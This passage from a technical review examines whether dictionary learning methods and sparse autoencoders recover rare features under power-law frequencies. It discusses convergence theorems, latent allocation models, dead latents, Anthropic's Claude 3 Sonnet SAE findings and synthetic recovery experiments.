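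Neither rate is a lower bound for all methods. Seeing the rarest atom even once takes about 1/p_min samples, so the best possible exponent on 1/p_min could be as low as 1.

The constants are also large. Because ρ contains k², the proven sample count contains k⁴. With k = 5, this factor and the numerical constants multiply the first row of the table by more than two million. The theorem also contains a constant C that may be as large as 42. With that value, the weighted-norm condition would require every frequency in the example to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁷, and the frequencies would exceed that limit even if all atoms were used equally often. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the requirements grow than for checking whether a particular dictionary meets them.

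### Limits on the most common atoms

The weighted-norm condition also rules out very common atoms. Column i of AD has length √p_i, and the norm of a matrix is at least the length of its longest column. So p_max can be at most of order 1/log m, which is about 0.07 in the running example.

If we ignore constants, the four most common atoms exceed this limit under Zipf's law, with frequencies from 0.35 down to 0.09, and eight atoms exceed it for s = 1.2. The most common atom also exceeds the limit of 1/6 in both cases. The rare atoms raise the sample count, but the theorem doesn't cover the power-law columns of the table as they stand because the common atoms violate its assumptions.

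A frequency curve with a flatter top can satisfy the limits, at least when few atoms are active. Ayonrinde's fit to SAEs has an exponent of about 1 and an offset of 6.8. On a curve of this shape with a million atoms and k = 5, the most common atom has a frequency of 0.054, which is below both limits if we ignore constants. But frequencies grow in proportion to k, so with more than about 15 active atoms, the most common atom's frequency would exceed 1/6. Llama Scope's SAEs have about 50 active latents per token, and some latents fire on more than 10% of tokens.

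The condition can fail even when every frequency is below the limit. With ±1 coefficients, (AD)(AD)ᵀ is the average of yyᵀ, so ‖AD‖² is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. Several moderately common atoms that point in similar directions can make this variance too large.

When all atoms are equally common and spread evenly over the space, the same condition allows k to be as large as order d/log m. Most of the theorems that assume uniform use allow k only up to about √d, so Ruetz and Schnass don't have to assume sparser codes to allow unequal frequencies.

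Their earlier work shows why common atoms matter even when the dictionary is known. In Ruetz and Schnass (2020), in *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*, the question is whether the atoms in a random support are nearly perpendicular, since algorithms need this to recover the coefficients. They measure the departure from perpendicularity by ‖A_SᵀA_S − I‖, where A_S contains the atoms in the support S. For r above a certain minimum, the probability that this exceeds r is at most

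216m · exp(−min{r²/(4e²h²), r/(2μ₀)}),

where μ₀ is the largest inner product between two atoms in absolute value and

h² = max_i Σ_{j≠i} w_j ⟨A_i, A_j⟩².

The sum weights each squared inner product by how often atom j is sampled. Suppose an atom has an inner product of 0.1 with every other atom. Under Zipf's law in the running example, the most common atom adds about 0.0035 to the sum, while the rarest half million atoms together add 0.0024. Ruetz and Schnass conclude that atoms used more often should be less coherent with the others.

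The limit on p_max seems to come partly from the way the 2023 proof works. An atom perpendicular to all the others would not interfere with them, and a method that knew its direction could remove it from every sample. But at a frequency of 0.5, it would still violate the weighted-norm condition, because the length of its column in AD depends only on its frequency.

### Mostly arbitrary supports

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan place far fewer restrictions on which atoms occur together. In their semirandom model, a fraction β of the samples have random supports, in which every atom has frequency about k/m and atoms are weakly correlated. An adversary sees these supports and then chooses any supports of at most k atoms for the other samples. The coefficients of every sample still have random signs. The algorithm isn't told which samples belong to the random part.

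In this model, an atom that the adversary never uses has frequency βk/m, while another may appear in almost every sample. The algorithm still recovers every atom of an incoherent dictionary in polynomial time, without a starting guess, for k up to roughly √d. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in d, m, k and 1/β. A smaller β requires more samples but doesn't reduce the permitted k or the accuracy.

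Data with power-law frequencies can fit this model, but β may be tiny. Suppose the supports in the running example come from rejective sampling with Zipf frequencies. For a fraction β of the samples to count as uniformly random, every possible support must occur at least β times as often as it would under uniform sampling. The least likely support consists of the five rarest atoms. Each is 14 times rarer than under uniform use, so the support is roughly 14⁵ times rarer, and β is about 1 in 600,000.

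With 50 active atoms and the same ratio, β would be around 10⁻⁵⁸, so a sample count polynomial in 1/β would be too large to be useful. The theorem allows the random part to deviate somewhat from uniform, which makes a larger β possible, but for nearly independent atoms β still shrinks exponentially with k. The model works much better when the data contain a separate group of samples with balanced supports.

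### A test that works for rare atoms

The algorithm's test for candidate atoms depends much less on balanced supports. With ±1 coefficients, it accepts a candidate whose inner products with the samples cluster near 0 and 1 in absolute value. The hard part of the proof is showing that no false candidate gives this pattern.

Let z be a unit vector that is not close to any atom. Its inner product with a sample is a sum of the numbers ⟨z, A_i⟩ over the active atoms, with random signs. Suppose all these numbers are small. A sum near 1 requires many of the signs to line up. Flipping a random third of the signs usually brings the sum to about 1/3, and the flipped pattern is just as likely as the original. So if values near 1 occur in some fraction of samples, values near 1/3 must occur at least about half as often, and the test rejects z. If the sum often reaches 1 without such an alignment, it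 is approximately normally distributed, so many of its values also fall between 0 and 1.

This argument uses only the random signs of the coefficients, so it works for any supports. It fails when z has a large inner product with some atom, such as 0.6. In that case, samples that contain that atom but no other atom with a large inner product with z give values near 0.6, so the test again rejects the candidate. Since z can have large inner products with only a few atoms, the test works if, for every atom i and every small set T of other atoms, at least a fraction q of the samples contain atom i and none of the atoms in T.

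The number of samples the test needs grows as 1/q times a polynomial in d, m, k and 1/δ. For independent atoms under Zipf's law, q is not much smaller than p_min. In the running example, about one in seven of the rarest atom's samples contain none of the 100 most common atoms. For s = 1.2, the fraction is closer to 1 in 1,000, mainly because the most common atom is active in 95% of all samples. Very common atoms therefore increase the number of samples needed but don't break the test's guarantee, whereas they do break the guarantees for MOD and ODL.

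Running the test on a fine grid of directions finds the whole dictionary for k up to d divided by a power of log m. The search takes exponential time, so it isn't practical. But it shows that the data contain enough information to determine the whole dictionary, including rare atoms, with a sample count that grows only as 1/p_min, apart from logarithms and the polynomial in the other quantities.

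### Finding the common atoms first

To run in polynomial time, the algorithm needs a short list of candidates instead of a grid. For every combination of several fixed samples, it computes an average weighted by those samples and gets candidates from it. This finds only atoms whose frequencies are within a logarithmic factor of p_max. The algorithm keeps the candidates that pass the test, which also refines each one by averaging the samples whose inner product with it is at least 1/2.

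The algorithm then solves a linear program, using only the atoms it has already found, to choose a subsample of the data in which one of the missing atoms is the most common. It searches for candidates again and repeats the process until it has every atom. In the semirandom model, a suitable subsample exists because all atoms are about equally common in the random part.

In a simple version of this idea, five known atoms each appear with frequency 0.1, the others appear with frequencies near 10⁻⁷, and all appear independently. Discarding every sample that contains any of the five leaves 59% of the data. The rare atoms are as frequent in the remaining samples as before, but the common atoms no longer obscure them.

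A power law is harder because there is no clear gap between common and rare atoms. Under Zipf's law in the running example, about 2% of samples contain none of the 1,000 most common atoms, and only about 2 in 10 million contain none of the 500,000 most common. Subsampling can discard fewer samples than this, because the known atoms only have to become less common than one of the missing atoms, not disappear. Still, the search uses less of the data as it moves towards rarer atoms.

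The search is also slow. Even with only three samples fixed at a time, a million samples give more than 10¹⁷ combinations. Under the model's assumptions, the algorithm can find rare atoms in polynomial time without a starting guess, but it is not a substitute for MOD, ODL or an SAE on large datasets.

### When three atoms must occur together

The test's condition fails when an atom never appears without certain other atoms. With ±1 coefficients, the dictionary can still be identifiable under Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's other condition, that every three atoms sometimes occur together.

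Four perpendicular atoms show why it is not enough for every pair to occur together. Suppose that each sample contains exactly two of them, with random signs, and that all six pairs are equally common. Now consider these four vectors:

- B_1 = (A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4)/2
- B_2 = (A_1 + A_2 − A_3 − A_4)/2
- B_3 = (A_1 − A_2 + A_3 − A_4)/2
- B_4 = (A_1 − A_2 − A_3 + A_4)/2

The B vectors also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The sample A_1 + A_2 equals B_1 + B_2, and A_1 − A_2 equals B_3 + B_4. Every other sample is also a sum or difference of exactly two B vectors. The 24 possible samples are the same for both dictionaries and equally likely, so no amount of data can distinguish the two. All four atoms have frequency 1/2, so unequal use does not cause the failure.

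Samples with three of the atoms would resolve the ambiguity. For example, A_1 + A_2 + A_3 needs all four B vectors, with coefficients of 3/2 and ±1/2. A sample with only A_1 would also resolve it, because A_1 is half the sum of all four B vectors.

In a large dictionary, however, any given three independent atoms rarely occur together. In the running example, they do so about once in 8 × 10¹⁵ samples even under uniform use, and for s = 1.2 the three rarest do so about once in 5 × 10²¹. With 8 billion samples and Zipf frequencies, every set of three has an expected count of at least one only among the 700 or so most common atoms.

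When atoms are used independently, they can satisfy the condition on avoiding small sets instead of the triple condition. The number of samples required then grows roughly as 1/p_min instead of 1/p_min³. The triple condition is useful mainly when supports are so strongly correlated that some atoms always appear with the same other atoms. The cube in Ruetz and Schnass's sample count comes from their bound on the variance, not from needing three atoms to appear together.

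### Who was first, and partial convergence

Ruetz and Schnass claim to be first, to the best of their knowledge, but that claim is too broad given Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's 2018 paper. The polynomial-time algorithm in that paper needs a random part of the data in which atoms are about equally common, but this part can be a tiny share of the whole. The paper's identifiability results need no such part, although the search takes exponential time. Ruetz and Schnass's claim is more convincing if it is limited to alternating minimization methods, such as MOD and ODL, on data with unequal frequencies throughout.

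Both papers aim to recover every atom. When atom frequencies follow a power law, partial recovery is often more realistic, and Ruetz and Schnass plan to study it next. They expect that many columns of a random starting guess will each clearly belong to one atom, and that these columns will converge close to their atoms even if the others don't. Proving this would support existing strategies that replace unsuccessful columns during training.

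The current proof doesn't extend easily to this case, because it assumes that thresholding almost never fails. In the Zipf example, 570,000 atoms are too rare for averaging to reach an error of 0.1 with 500 million samples. If the guess lacked these atoms, about a quarter of the samples would contain at least one atom that thresholding could not find. For the same frequencies and accuracy, the proof allows thresholding to fail in at most about 1 in 300 trillion samples. Random signs should make many of the resulting errors cancel, so the common atoms may still converge, but a proof would have to bound the errors that remain.

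## Why does a sparse autoencoder leave rare features out?

An SAE can lack a feature that appears thousands of times in its training data. It may have fewer latents than the language model has features, so that its loss is lowest when all the latents represent other features. Or it may have enough latents, but training never moves one of them to the feature's direction. The convergence theorem for MOD and ODL rules out both problems by assuming that the algorithm has one column for every atom and that each column starts close enough to its atom.

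### Dividing latents among features

Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as the problem of dividing N latents among features. They assume that each latent fires for only one feature, that its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. Losses on active features then add up, and the expected loss is

Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ_i n_i = N.

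Here n_i is the number of latents that feature i receives, and L_i(n_i) is the average loss from feature i when it is active. Features in superposition can't all be perpendicular, because there are more of them than dimensions. Michaud and colleagues assume they are anyway, which is inaccurate but keeps the problem solvable.

If all features are simply on or off, the N latents go to the N most common ones, and each saves p_i(1 − λ), where λ is the sparsity penalty. The loss that a wider SAE could still remove is then

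(1 − λ) Σ_{i>N} p_i.

Suppose p_i = c·i^(−(1+α)), a power law with exponent s = 1 + α. If α is positive and the list of features is very long, an integral approximates the sum:

Σ_{i>N} p_i ≈ ∫_N^∞ c·x^(−(1+α)) dx = (c/α)·N^(−α).

This is the scaling law N^(−α). For s = 1.5, halving the removable loss takes 4 times as many latents, and for s = 1.2 it takes 32 times as many. Under Zipf's law, α is zero and the sum over a dictionary of m features is about c·ln(m/N), so the loss falls more slowly than any power of N.

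In the running example with a million atoms, an SAE with 100,000 latents would lack 90% of the atoms. The missing atoms would account for 16% of all activations under Zipf's law, but only 3.5% if s = 1.2.

It is tempting to blame the sparsity penalty for the missing features, but in this model the penalty treats common and rare features alike. Consider an on-off feature of strength a. Without a latent, it costs a² whenever it is active. With a latent that outputs z, it costs (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. The expected gain from adding the latent is therefore

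p_i (a − λ/2)².

Giving a feature its own latent improves reconstruction and adds to the penalty only when the feature is active, so both effects are proportional to its frequency p_i. The net gain is therefore positive for every feature whose magnitude a is above λ/2, however rare it is. The penalty can exclude weak features, but a rare feature above this threshold is left out only if another use of the latent would reduce the loss more.

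### When splitting a common feature gains more

An autoencoder can also use an extra latent to reduce the loss on a feature it already covers. Suppose one more latent would reduce the loss on a feature of frequency 0.01 by 1%. Ignoring the penalty, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, the same as from completely covering a new feature of frequency 0.0001. If the common feature has frequency 0.1, a 0.1% reduction gives the same gain.

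On-off features leave nothing to gain from such refinements, but feature manifolds may. Michaud and colleagues model a manifold by a loss that keeps falling as it receives more latents, L(n) = n^(−β). If every feature behaves this way, the best division makes the gain from one more latent equal across features. That gain is βp_i·n_i^(−(1+β)), so

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

When β is larger than α, the latents spread out, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. When β is smaller, latents accumulate on the common features, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE ten times as wide finds five times as many features.

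The same balance of gains explains their simulation with a single manifold, in which 100 million latents find only 3 million features. Frequencies there follow a power law with s = 1.5. If D is the number of features found and n the number of latents on the manifold, the SAE stops adding features when

βn^(−(1+β)) = D^(−s).

With β = 0.05 and n + D = 100 million, D is 2.9 million. Moving 94 million latents from the manifold to the next 94 million features would remove almost all of the remaining loss from those features, but it would add about 80 times that much loss on the manifold.

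The result depends heavily on the frequency exponent. Solving the same equation for other exponents gives:

| Exponent s | Latents on the manifold | Features found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 98 million |
| 1.2 | 43 million | 57 million |
| 1.5 | 97 million | 3 million |

A single manifold of this kind would hardly matter under Zipf's law. This makes the uncertainty about the true exponent more serious, since exponents between 1 and 1.2 fit the middle ranks of latents about equally well.

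Michaud and colleagues also measured frequency slopes between −0.57 and −0.74 in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, an open collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. They interpreted these slopes as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative. If the slopes described the features themselves, latents would not pile up on manifolds. However, a flat curve doesn't rule out splitting, because splitting common features produces many latents of similar frequency, which flattens the curve.

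The value of β is just as uncertain. In toy experiments by Michaud and colleagues, SAEs trained on high-dimensional hollow spheres kept reducing the loss up to at least 10,000 latents, with a β of roughly 0.05 for dimensions 6 to 8. When the vectors varied in length as well as direction, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. The researchers consider this case more realistic, since features fire with different strengths.

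If latents in real SAEs were crowding onto manifolds, many of them should have nearly identical decoder columns. In Gemma Scope SAEs, few did. Between 10 and 100 latents in some of these SAEs had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined more closely, those neighbors were dead. An SAE trained on an image model had many more close pairs, though some may just be duplicates. For language models, the evidence so far is against extreme crowding, at least at these widths.

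### Concept frequency and width in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested the link between rarity and SAE width on a commercial language model. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then looked for latents that stood for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt and had Claude describe what the five most active latents respond to. A human judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

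Templeton and colleagues found that concepts common in the training data nearly always had a latent, while rare ones usually did not. For each of three SAEs, they estimated the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent. This threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that had not died in training). The widest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. When they plotted the chance of having a latent against the concept's frequency multiplied by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided.

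As a rough rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens should need an SAE with about a billion live latents. If each feature must also appear a fixed number of times before an SAE can learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents.

The rule fits the allocation model with on-off features. Under Zipf's law, the N-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/N, so an SAE that covers the N most common features has a threshold proportional to 1/N. But the test can't distinguish Zipf's law from a slightly steeper curve, because the number of live latents differed by a factor of only about 11 between the narrowest and widest SAEs. With an exponent of s = 1.2, the rescaled threshold would shift by a factor of 1.6 over that range, which is easy to miss on a logarithmic axis. Extending the rule to a billion latents means extrapolating by a further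 factor of about 80.

Templeton and colleagues also measured a concept's frequency informally, by searching for its name, which counts the verb "lead" as the metal. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. A missing latent could mean that the SAE failed to find a feature or that Claude never formed one.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the widest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. This is only partial evidence that the SAE left features out, because the model may have represented the other boroughs as combinations of broader features instead of having a separate feature for each. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

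Some of the extra latents in the wider SAEs split concepts that the narrowest SAE already represented, and others represented new concepts. One latent for San Francisco in the narrowest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the widest. A group of latents for earthquakes appeared only in the two wider SAEs, and the narrowest had nothing similar.

### Features that may stay out of reach

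Chris Olah extended the argument from missing concepts in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). An SAE with about 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah supposed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests that the full number of features is at least a hundred times larger and the missing ones are correspondingly rarer.

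He adds that a model might have features for individual memorized passages, which could be extremely numerous and active on almost no other text. Most features might then be too rare for dictionary learning to find. He compares these rare features to dark matter, in the older sense of matter that astronomers can detect only through its influence. He writes that features below some frequency may be impossible to resolve without major advances, but he leaves open whether far more efficient methods exist.

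Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and the estimate deserves no more weight than that. Its weak step is inferring the number of features from the number of facts. To recall facts about a hundred coffee shops, the model must store a hundred sets of facts in its weights, but it may represent each shop as a combination of features for coffee, a street and a name. There could then be far fewer features than things the model has stored facts about. If Olah's count is right, the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet implies more than a billion live latents.

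### Dead latents

The allocation model assumes that an SAE uses all its latents, but in practice many go unused. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the narrowest of their three SAEs, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest. The widest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones.

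The widest SAE lacked latents for about 40% of the boroughs even though about 22 million of its latents were idle, so a shortage of latents alone can't explain the gaps. In the allocation model, giving an idle latent to any missing feature of ordinary strength would lower the loss.

A latent that dies rarely recovers. When a latent outputs zero, a small change in its encoder weights still leaves the output at zero, and its decoder column has no effect on the reconstruction, so neither receives a gradient. A latent that outputs zero on every token therefore stops learning, and can fire again only if something else changes, such as the offset b_pre that all latents share. The same happens under TopK to a latent that never ranks among the k largest.

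Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no measures to prevent it. When they initialized the encoder differently and added a loss term for dead latents, only 7% were dead in their SAE with 16 million latents. Most dead latents in such SAEs therefore result from a failure of training rather than from the language model running out of features. These figures describe SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-2 small and GPT-4 trained with 2024 methods, so they don't show what share of latents is dead in a current SAE.

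Some latents counted as dead may only be rare. In the widest SAE, concepts stopped having latents at a frequency of about 1 in 12 million tokens, so a sample of 10 million tokens is too small to show whether a latent for a concept that rare is dead.

### Too few gradients

A live latent must still learn the rare feature from few examples. Suppose the feature has frequency 10⁻⁷ and each training step uses 2,048 tokens, the batch size in Michaud and colleagues' toy experiments. The feature then appears about once every 4,900 steps, or about 20 times in 100,000 steps. Between appearances, a latent that fires only for this feature receives no gradient.

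The optimizer partly makes up for the long gaps. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. With Adam's usual settings, a single isolated gradient moves a weight by about 30 times the learning rate in total, almost regardless of the gradient's size. So a latent that already responds only to the rare feature can learn a fair amount from 20 appearances.

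At the start of training, no latent is in that position. Suppose the latent closest to the rare feature also fires on 1 in 10,000 tokens for other reasons. For every activation that involves the rare feature, it has about 1,000 that don't, and these pull it towards whatever the other tokens have in common. Ruetz and Schnass's proof rules this out by requiring false activations to be much rarer than the rarest atom. An SAE with random starting weights isn't guaranteed to meet this requirement, and more data of the same kind doesn't change the ratio of false to true activations.

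Wider SAEs also tend to get less data per latent. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needed to converge grew as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. If an SAE for GPT-4 had 1,000 times as many latents but the same number active per token, each latent would have fired about one-eleventh as many times, on average, by the time the SAE converged. They note that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens that give each latent a gradient would approach zero.

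Convergence here means that the total loss has nearly stopped falling. Rare features contribute very little to that loss, so their latents could still be far from the right directions when training appears finished. The largest SAE in that study was trained on 40 billion tokens, so a feature active on one token in a billion would have appeared about 40 times.

The choice of training length can make an SAE leave out more rare features. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for their widest SAE to minimize the loss for a fixed amount of computation. At the compute budgets they tested, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with the budget than the best number of steps did, so a larger budget spent this way gives each latent fewer tokens on average. A rare feature affects the loss too little to change the chosen number of steps.

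### A theorem in which sparsity helps

So far, rarity has only made features harder to learn. The theorem on extreme sparsity in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* seems to point the other way, since the true features minimize the SAE's loss in that limit. It considers an SAE that uses one matrix W for both encoding and decoding, with no offsets and no sparsity penalty. Its loss is

E‖y − Wᵀ ReLU(Wy)‖².

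The coefficients in y = Ax are independent and never negative, and every feature is active with the same probability q. The SAE has at least as many latents as features, and no two features have a positive inner product.

Suppose the SAE's directions are the true features, so W = Aᵀ, and a sample contains only feature i, with coefficient x_i. The latent for feature i then outputs x_i. Every other latent's input is x_i times an inner product that is zero or negative, so ReLU sets its output to zero. The reconstruction is therefore x_i A_i, which equals the sample.

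Errors can arise only in samples with two or more active features. Suppose there are m features, each active with probability q. When mq is small, a sample contains exactly one active feature with probability about mq, and more than one with probability about (mq)²/2. As q approaches zero, almost every non-empty sample contains a single feature, so the true features achieve the lowest possible loss to leading order.

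The paper also claims that this solution is unique when the numbers of latents and features are equal, but that is not true as stated. A counterexample has four features in the plane, pointing right, left, up and down, and an SAE whose four directions are turned 45 degrees from them. A sample of length 1 pointing right activates the two latents on either side of it at 0.71 each, and their contributions add up to exactly the sample. These four latents reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly, although none of them matches a feature. The proof works through the case of two perpendicular features and extends the result to all dictionaries without further argument.

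A sparsity penalty would break this tie in favor of the true features, because the activations for that sample add up to 1.41 in the turned dictionary instead of 1. More generally, latents with directions of length 1 can reconstruct a vector of length 1 only if their activations total at least 1, and the total is exactly 1 only if every active latent points along the vector. So on samples with a single feature, a latent in the feature's own direction gives the lowest penalty for a given reconstruction.

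The condition on inner products is restrictive, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative. With d = 10,000, this allows 20,000 features, far fewer than the million in the running example. The paper's synthetic data also exceeds the limit, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 are allowed. An SAE that keeps only its largest latent would not need the condition, because a feature's inner product with itself is larger than its inner product with any other feature.

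### Shrinking features and a reweighted loss

When several features are active at once, even an SAE with the true directions can give the wrong codes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of two features that point in opposite directions, with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The sample contains only their difference, 0.2, so the SAE outputs 0.2 for the stronger feature and 0 for the weaker one. With three features spaced evenly around a circle and strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, it outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. The paper calls these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing.

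How often a rare feature shrinks or vanishes when it appears depends on how often the features opposed to it are active. If a feature has frequency 10⁻⁷ and its opposite is active independently with frequency 0.3, the feature shrinks or vanishes in 30% of its appearances. That percentage would be the same if the feature were a thousand times more common.

The paper proposes a reweighted loss to reduce the damage. Let e = x − ReLU(AᵀAx) be the error in the codes when the SAE has the true directions. The reconstruction error then differs from the squared error in the codes by

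eᵀ(AᵀA − I)e.

If the loss gives each input dimension its own weight, the middle matrix becomes AᵀΓ²A − I, where Γ is a diagonal matrix of weights. Well-chosen weights can shrink the difference between the reconstruction error and the error in the codes, so reducing the first also tends to reduce the second. They can't remove the difference in general when the dictionary is overcomplete, because AᵀΓ²A has rank at most d while the identity matrix has rank m. For some errors in the codes, the difference therefore stays as large as the error itself.

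Experiments on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, used a loss with weights based on variance. Another language model described what each latent responds to, then used that description to predict the latent's activations on new text. The reweighted loss raised the accuracy of these predictions by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

This is evidence that the latents are more interpretable, but it provides little evidence about rare features. The variance of an on-off feature with fixed strength is nearly proportional to its frequency, so weights that grow with variance favor common features unless the rare ones fire much more strongly. The theory behind the loss also assumes that every feature is equally common, so it doesn't cover unequal frequencies.

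### The exact distribution and a finite sample

The sparsity theorem applies only when samples rarely contain more than one feature, which is a much stronger condition than each feature being rare. In the running example with uniform use, each atom is active in only 5 of every million samples, but every sample contains five atoms, so the theorem does not apply. Claude 3 Sonnet is even further from meeting the condition, since its SAEs had up to 300 active latents on an average token.

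A feature's own rarity also doesn't make it easier to learn if the features that appear with it are common. Learning it depends on how many other features are active in the samples where it appears. Under a power law with independent features, that number is about the same for rare and common features. A rare feature does make the others slightly easier to learn, because it interferes with them less often.

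Where samples do contain at most one feature, the argument extends to unequal frequencies. The expected loss is then approximately

Σ_i p_i ℓ_i,

where ℓ_i is the average loss on samples that contain only feature i. If the SAE is wide enough to make every ℓ_i zero, the minimum of this sum includes a latent for every feature. A frequency of 10⁻⁷ counts as much as one of 0.1, because any positive number times a positive loss is still above zero. This holds for the exact expectation, which corresponds to unlimited data and a perfect search for the minimum.

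With finite data, the loss is an average over the sample, so the share of samples containing each feature replaces its frequency p_i. For a feature that never appeared, that share is zero, and its latent can point anywhere without affecting the loss. Suppose there are 200 features, each with frequency 10⁻⁷, and a million samples. Only about 20 samples contain any feature, and almost none contain two, so the theorem's sparsity condition holds nearly perfectly. But each feature has a 90% probability of being missing from the data, and an SAE trained on this sample could learn at most about 20 of the 200. If the features were even rarer, there would be less interference, but fewer of them would appear in the data.

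Even when every feature appears, leaving out one with a small p_i raises the loss only slightly. Omitting a feature of frequency 10⁻⁷ raises the loss one millionth as much as omitting an equally strong one of frequency 0.1. Training that stops when the loss is within one part in a million of its minimum could therefore miss many of the rarest features, even though the dictionary that exactly minimizes the loss contains them all.

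## Do experiments show that rare features are recovered less often?

Yes, but few experiments isolate rarity as the cause. The best evidence comes from synthetic data, where researchers can change the atoms' frequencies while holding everything else fixed. In language models, latents that rarely fire match less closely across training runs. Poor matches can also come from too few latents, split features or unfinished training, and most studies don't separate these causes.

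### The same SAE with equal and unequal frequencies

Korznikov and colleagues repeated their test of 3,200 atoms in 100 dimensions with unequal frequencies. They drew the base-10 logarithm of each atom's frequency uniformly at random between −5.5 and −1.2, so the most common atoms were active in about 1 in 16 samples and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. The average number of active atoms was still about 20.

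The test included JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs as well as TopK and BatchTopK. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold and outputs zero when its input is below that threshold. A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once, so the smaller ones have to reconstruct the data without the latents found only in the larger ones.

| Design | Atoms recovered, equal frequencies | Atoms recovered, unequal frequencies |
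|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, almost all the recovered atoms were among the most common. The Matryoshka SAE recovered slightly more atoms of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

The drop between the two TopK results, from 99.9% to 43%, must come from the change in frequencies, because the setup rules out three other causes. The SAE had one latent per atom, so it had enough latents. Atoms were active independently, so none was hidden by another that was always active with it. Each atom was a single direction, so there was no manifold for the SAE to split.

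The other three designs don't support the same conclusion, because their recovery rose from almost nothing when all atoms were equally common to 7–9% when frequencies were unequal. An atom active in 1 in 16 samples is apparently easier for them to learn than one active in 1 in 160.

Explained variance was about 71% for all four designs, so it did not show these differences. If the atoms each SAE found were exactly the most common ones, TopK's atoms would account for about 99% of all activations, and the other designs' atoms for only 50% to 60%.

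The logarithms of these frequencies are spread evenly, so frequency falls exponentially with rank rather than as a power law, and the rarest atoms are much rarer than under Zipf's law. Under Zipf's law with frequencies capped at 1, the same number of atoms and 20 active on average, the rarest atom would be active in about 1 in 1,300 samples. More than half the atoms in the experiment are rarer than that. If TopK recovered exactly the most common 43% of atoms, its cut-off would be a frequency of about 1 in 1,100. With that cut-off, it would recover nearly 90% of the atoms under Zipf's law. So the 43% figure shows that TopK misses rare atoms, but it doesn't predict how many TopK would miss in a Zipfian dictionary.

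### Why TopK missed the rare atoms

A shortage of examples probably explains only part of the loss. If an observer knew which samples contained an atom, averaging those samples would estimate the atom with a cosine of 0.8 after about 34 appearances when 20 atoms are active. An atom at the cut-off appears that often in about 40,000 samples, which is a small training set for an SAE. The rarest atoms would need about 11 million samples.

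Another possible cause is that each sample has too many active atoms. Most recovery theorems limit the number to roughly √d, which is 10 here, but these data have 20. If an encoder took the inner product of each sample with every true atom, I estimate from the atoms' random directions that about 50 inactive atoms would score higher than a typical active one. A learned encoder may do somewhat better, but even with the true dictionary, an SAE could reconstruct such data poorly, and it might reduce its loss more by using its latents for mixtures of common atoms.

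Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction objective favors frequent features, but the optimizer could also have failed to reach a better dictionary. Researchers could test this by building an SAE from the true atoms and comparing its loss with the trained SAE's, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did for correlated features. If the trained SAE has the lower loss, better optimization alone would not recover the rare atoms.

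### Zipfian data with too few latents

*Position* argues that researchers should routinely check whether training runs agree, and it tests SAEs on data with Zipfian feature frequencies. To measure agreement, it pairs the columns of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their total absolute cosine similarity, then averages that similarity over the pairs. This score can compare two training runs, or one run with the true dictionary.

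Agreement between runs can be low even when all atoms are equally common. With 80 atoms and 160 latents, TopK SAEs scored 0.95 against the true dictionary but 0.77 against each other, because there were several good candidate latents for the same atom and the one chosen differed between runs. With 800 atoms and 80 latents, the scores were about 0.74 and 0.62.

The Zipfian experiment also has 800 atoms and 80 latents. The atoms form ten groups of 80. Each sample contains eight atoms from a single group, which is chosen with a probability that falls as a power of its rank. After training, the more common groups matched more latents, and matched them more closely. The number of latents matched to a group grew roughly as its probability to the power β, with β between 1.26 and 1.46 for Zipf exponents from 1 to 2. For a Zipf exponent of 1, this formula gives the most common group about 36 latents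 and the rarest fewer than two.

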